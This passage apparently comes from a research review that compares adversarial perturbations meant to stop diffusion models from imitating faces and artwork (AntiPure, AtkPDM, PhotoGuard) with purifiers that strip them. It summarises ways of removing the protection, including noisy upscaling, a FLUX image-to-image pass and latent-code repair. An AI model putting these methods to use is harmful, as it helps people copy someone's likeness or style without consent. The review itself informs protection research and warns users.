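$$\mathbb{E}_{t,\varepsilon}\left[L_{\text{noise}}+0.5\,e^{\bar\alpha_t-1}L_{\text{freq}}+0.5\,e^{-\left\|\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,999)-\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\right\|_2^2}\right],$$

where $L_{\text{noise}}$ is the denoising loss and $t$ covers only the steps that the purifier uses. The factor $e^{\bar\alpha_t-1}$ is meant to strengthen the frequency term at the lowest noise levels. But over the first ten steps of the standard schedule it stays between 0.998 and 1, so it makes practically no difference.

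The attack takes 100 steps with a budget of 16/255 on pixel values from −1 to 1, which allows a change of 8 levels out of 255. It never sends gradients through the whole purification process because that would need too much memory.

### What AntiPure achieved

The experiments used two sets of face photographs with 50 people in each. For every person, Yang and colleagues perturbed four photographs, purified them with GrIDPure in two rounds of 20 passes, and retrained Stable Diffusion 2.1 on the results. The table shows what each term contributed when the retraining used DreamBooth. Each cell gives the FID of the generated pictures, followed by their face similarity to the real person. Higher FID and lower similarity indicate better protection.

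| Objective | CelebA-HQ | VGGFace2 |
|---|---|---|
| Denoising loss | 69.1; 0.629 | 76.3; 0.596 |
| With frequency guidance | 65.7; 0.625 | 74.9; 0.564 |
| With timestep guidance | 74.4; 0.649 | 76.8; 0.590 |
| With both | 81.2; 0.611 | 90.8; 0.548 |

The two terms work far better together than separately, as measured by FID. Yang and colleagues think this is because the wrong step number disturbs the frequency content of the predicted noise, which helps the frequency term. The benefit of combining the terms is less clear from face similarity. When the imitator used LoRA on CelebA-HQ, similarity was 0.585 with frequency guidance alone and 0.584 with the full method.

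AntiPure did better against LoRA than against DreamBooth. On VGGFace2, it raised FID to 127.7 and lowered face similarity to 0.543. Anti-DreamBooth, the strongest of the four earlier protections in the main comparison, reached 117.9 and 0.572. AntiPure kept its lead in face similarity when the imitator retrained Stable Diffusion 1.5 instead. Its perturbations were the least visible by one version of LPIPS, scoring 0.139 on CelebA-HQ compared with 0.202 for Anti-DreamBooth.

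A separate test on CelebA-HQ varied the number of purification passes.

| Purification passes | Anti-DreamBooth | AntiPure |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 124.6; 0.602 | 54.5; 0.636 |
| 20 | 84.8; 0.635 | 60.0; 0.627 |
| 30 | 81.2; 0.647 | 68.8; 0.608 |
| 40 | 77.3; 0.639 | 78.2; 0.599 |

Anti-DreamBooth's protection weakens with more purification, while AntiPure's strengthens, as expected from an attack on the purifier itself. After ten passes, Anti-DreamBooth, the older method, still protected better on both measures, so an imitator who purifies only lightly would have more trouble with it.

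After 40 passes the two methods have almost the same FID, about 78, while a model trained on clean, unpurified photographs scores 37.4. Repeated purification may therefore cause much of the increase in FID by itself. Each pass adds very little noise, and Pavlova and Wei found that denoisers can drift away from the clean image at such low noise levels. Purifying clean photographs 40 times would show how much of the increase comes from the purifier. The remaining difference in face similarity suggests that AntiPure has some effect, but a smaller one than the FID alone implies.

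Yang and colleagues call it "unfeasible" to distort a picture's meaning through the purifier the way ordinary protections distort an imitator's output. The face detector missed only 10% of the pictures on CelebA-HQ, about the same as the 11% for clean, unpurified photographs. AntiPure leaves speckle and patches of odd texture on the face. Yang and colleagues argue that these flaws let people recognise the pictures as fake, but they report no test with viewers. The attack also assumes full access to the purifier, and they leave better transfer to unknown purifiers for later work.

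### Different noise, different budgets

AtkPDM corrupted images of churches and faces under very different conditions from those that limited AntiPure, so the two results need not conflict. AntiPure had to act within ten low-noise steps, where errors in the predicted noise barely change the image. AtkPDM disturbed an edit that began at step 500, when the image's layout could still change.

The perturbations also differ in size. AntiPure changes each colour value by at most 8 levels out of 255. AtkPDM+ has no such limit, and its typical change on the church photographs is about 9 levels based on the reported PSNR, or perhaps 16 to 20 if that PSNR is wrong.

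The losses also differ. AntiPure's loss uses only the denoiser's output, and Yang and colleagues never tried to maximise movement in the bottleneck, so we can't tell from their results whether a feature loss would do better against a purifier at the same noise level and budget. Running AtkPDM's loss against GrIDPure, with perturbations limited to 8 levels, would test this. The opposite test would be to run AntiPure's loss against an SDEdit edit from step 500, with AtkPDM's limit on appearance.

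Kassis and colleagues used smooth perturbations to defeat DiffPure as a defence for classifiers, so we can't assume that every purifier is safe. AntiPure measurably disturbs a purifier but still leaves a usable picture of the person.

### Protections against newer purifiers

Recent work suggests that a determined attempt can remove most protective perturbations. Park and colleagues generate perturbations with a small diffusion model, and they trained their method to withstand JPEG compression, resizing and added noise. They also put unprotected photographs through every purifier, a baseline missing from the AtkPDM and AntiPure tests. The table gives their face score after an imitator retrained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on ten people's photographs. Lower scores mean better protection.

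| Purification | No protection | PhotoGuard | Their method |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.406 | 0.172 | 0.070 |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 0.420 | 0.408 | 0.123 |
| Halve the size and restore it | 0.415 | 0.404 | 0.176 |
| WebP, quality 75 | 0.437 | 0.453 | 0.221 |
| Noisy upscaling | 0.408 | 0.413 | 0.411 |
| FLUX image-to-image | 0.389 | 0.410 | 0.373 |

Ordinary compression undid PhotoGuard's protection. The new method kept much of its effect under light processing, including WebP compression, which was not part of its training. Noisy upscaling, which adds noise and then enlarges the picture with a diffusion model, removed all of the new method's protection. A light pass through FLUX.1 with the prompt "Denoise the image" removed nearly all of it.

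FLUX.1 is a latent model, like the purifiers that failed in Xue and Chen's test, but it probably succeeds because its encoder is different. Perturbations made for Stable Diffusion transfer to other versions with nearly the same encoder. FLUX.1 and SDXL each have their own, and the older protections also failed on SDXL. A purifier can therefore work in latent space, provided that the perturbation doesn't fool its encoder.

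An attacker can also repair the latent code directly. Xu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Bypassing Copyright Protection in Diffusion-based Customization via Two-Stage Latent Feature Optimization*, find that with existing protections, decoding a protected photograph's code no longer reproduces the photograph, even though the photograph still looks normal. Their method searches for a better code in two stages, first removing high-frequency noise and then matching the visible picture. It outperformed DiffPure and GrIDPure, and it does not require knowing which protection the owner used. The method works because the protections damage the code and not what the picture shows. If AtkPDM works by altering the picture itself, matching the visible picture would preserve the alteration.

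Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need*, report that general image-to-image models are sufficient as purifiers. In their user study of images protected with *Mist*, the purified images were high quality and kept the expected style and content. They also tried to build protections that account for their purifier by including it in two protection pipelines, but both attempts failed.

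Artists and people who post photographs risk trusting protective perturbations too much. *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists from Generative AI* studied protection tools with millions of downloads and concluded that they give "a false sense of security", because simple methods such as upscaling bypass them. A perturbation may still stop someone who feeds a posted picture straight into a vulnerable model. But it isn't a good reason to publish a picture the owner would otherwise keep private, because copies stay online while purifiers improve.

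Feature-directed attacks haven't yet changed this advice. AtkPDM has not been tested against the purifiers that removed the other protections, and AntiPure leaves most faces detectable and only somewhat less recognisable. Park and colleagues suggest training their perturbation model with generative purifiers, which would take more compute but not slow down protecting each photograph. They haven't tested whether the resulting perturbations would survive purification.
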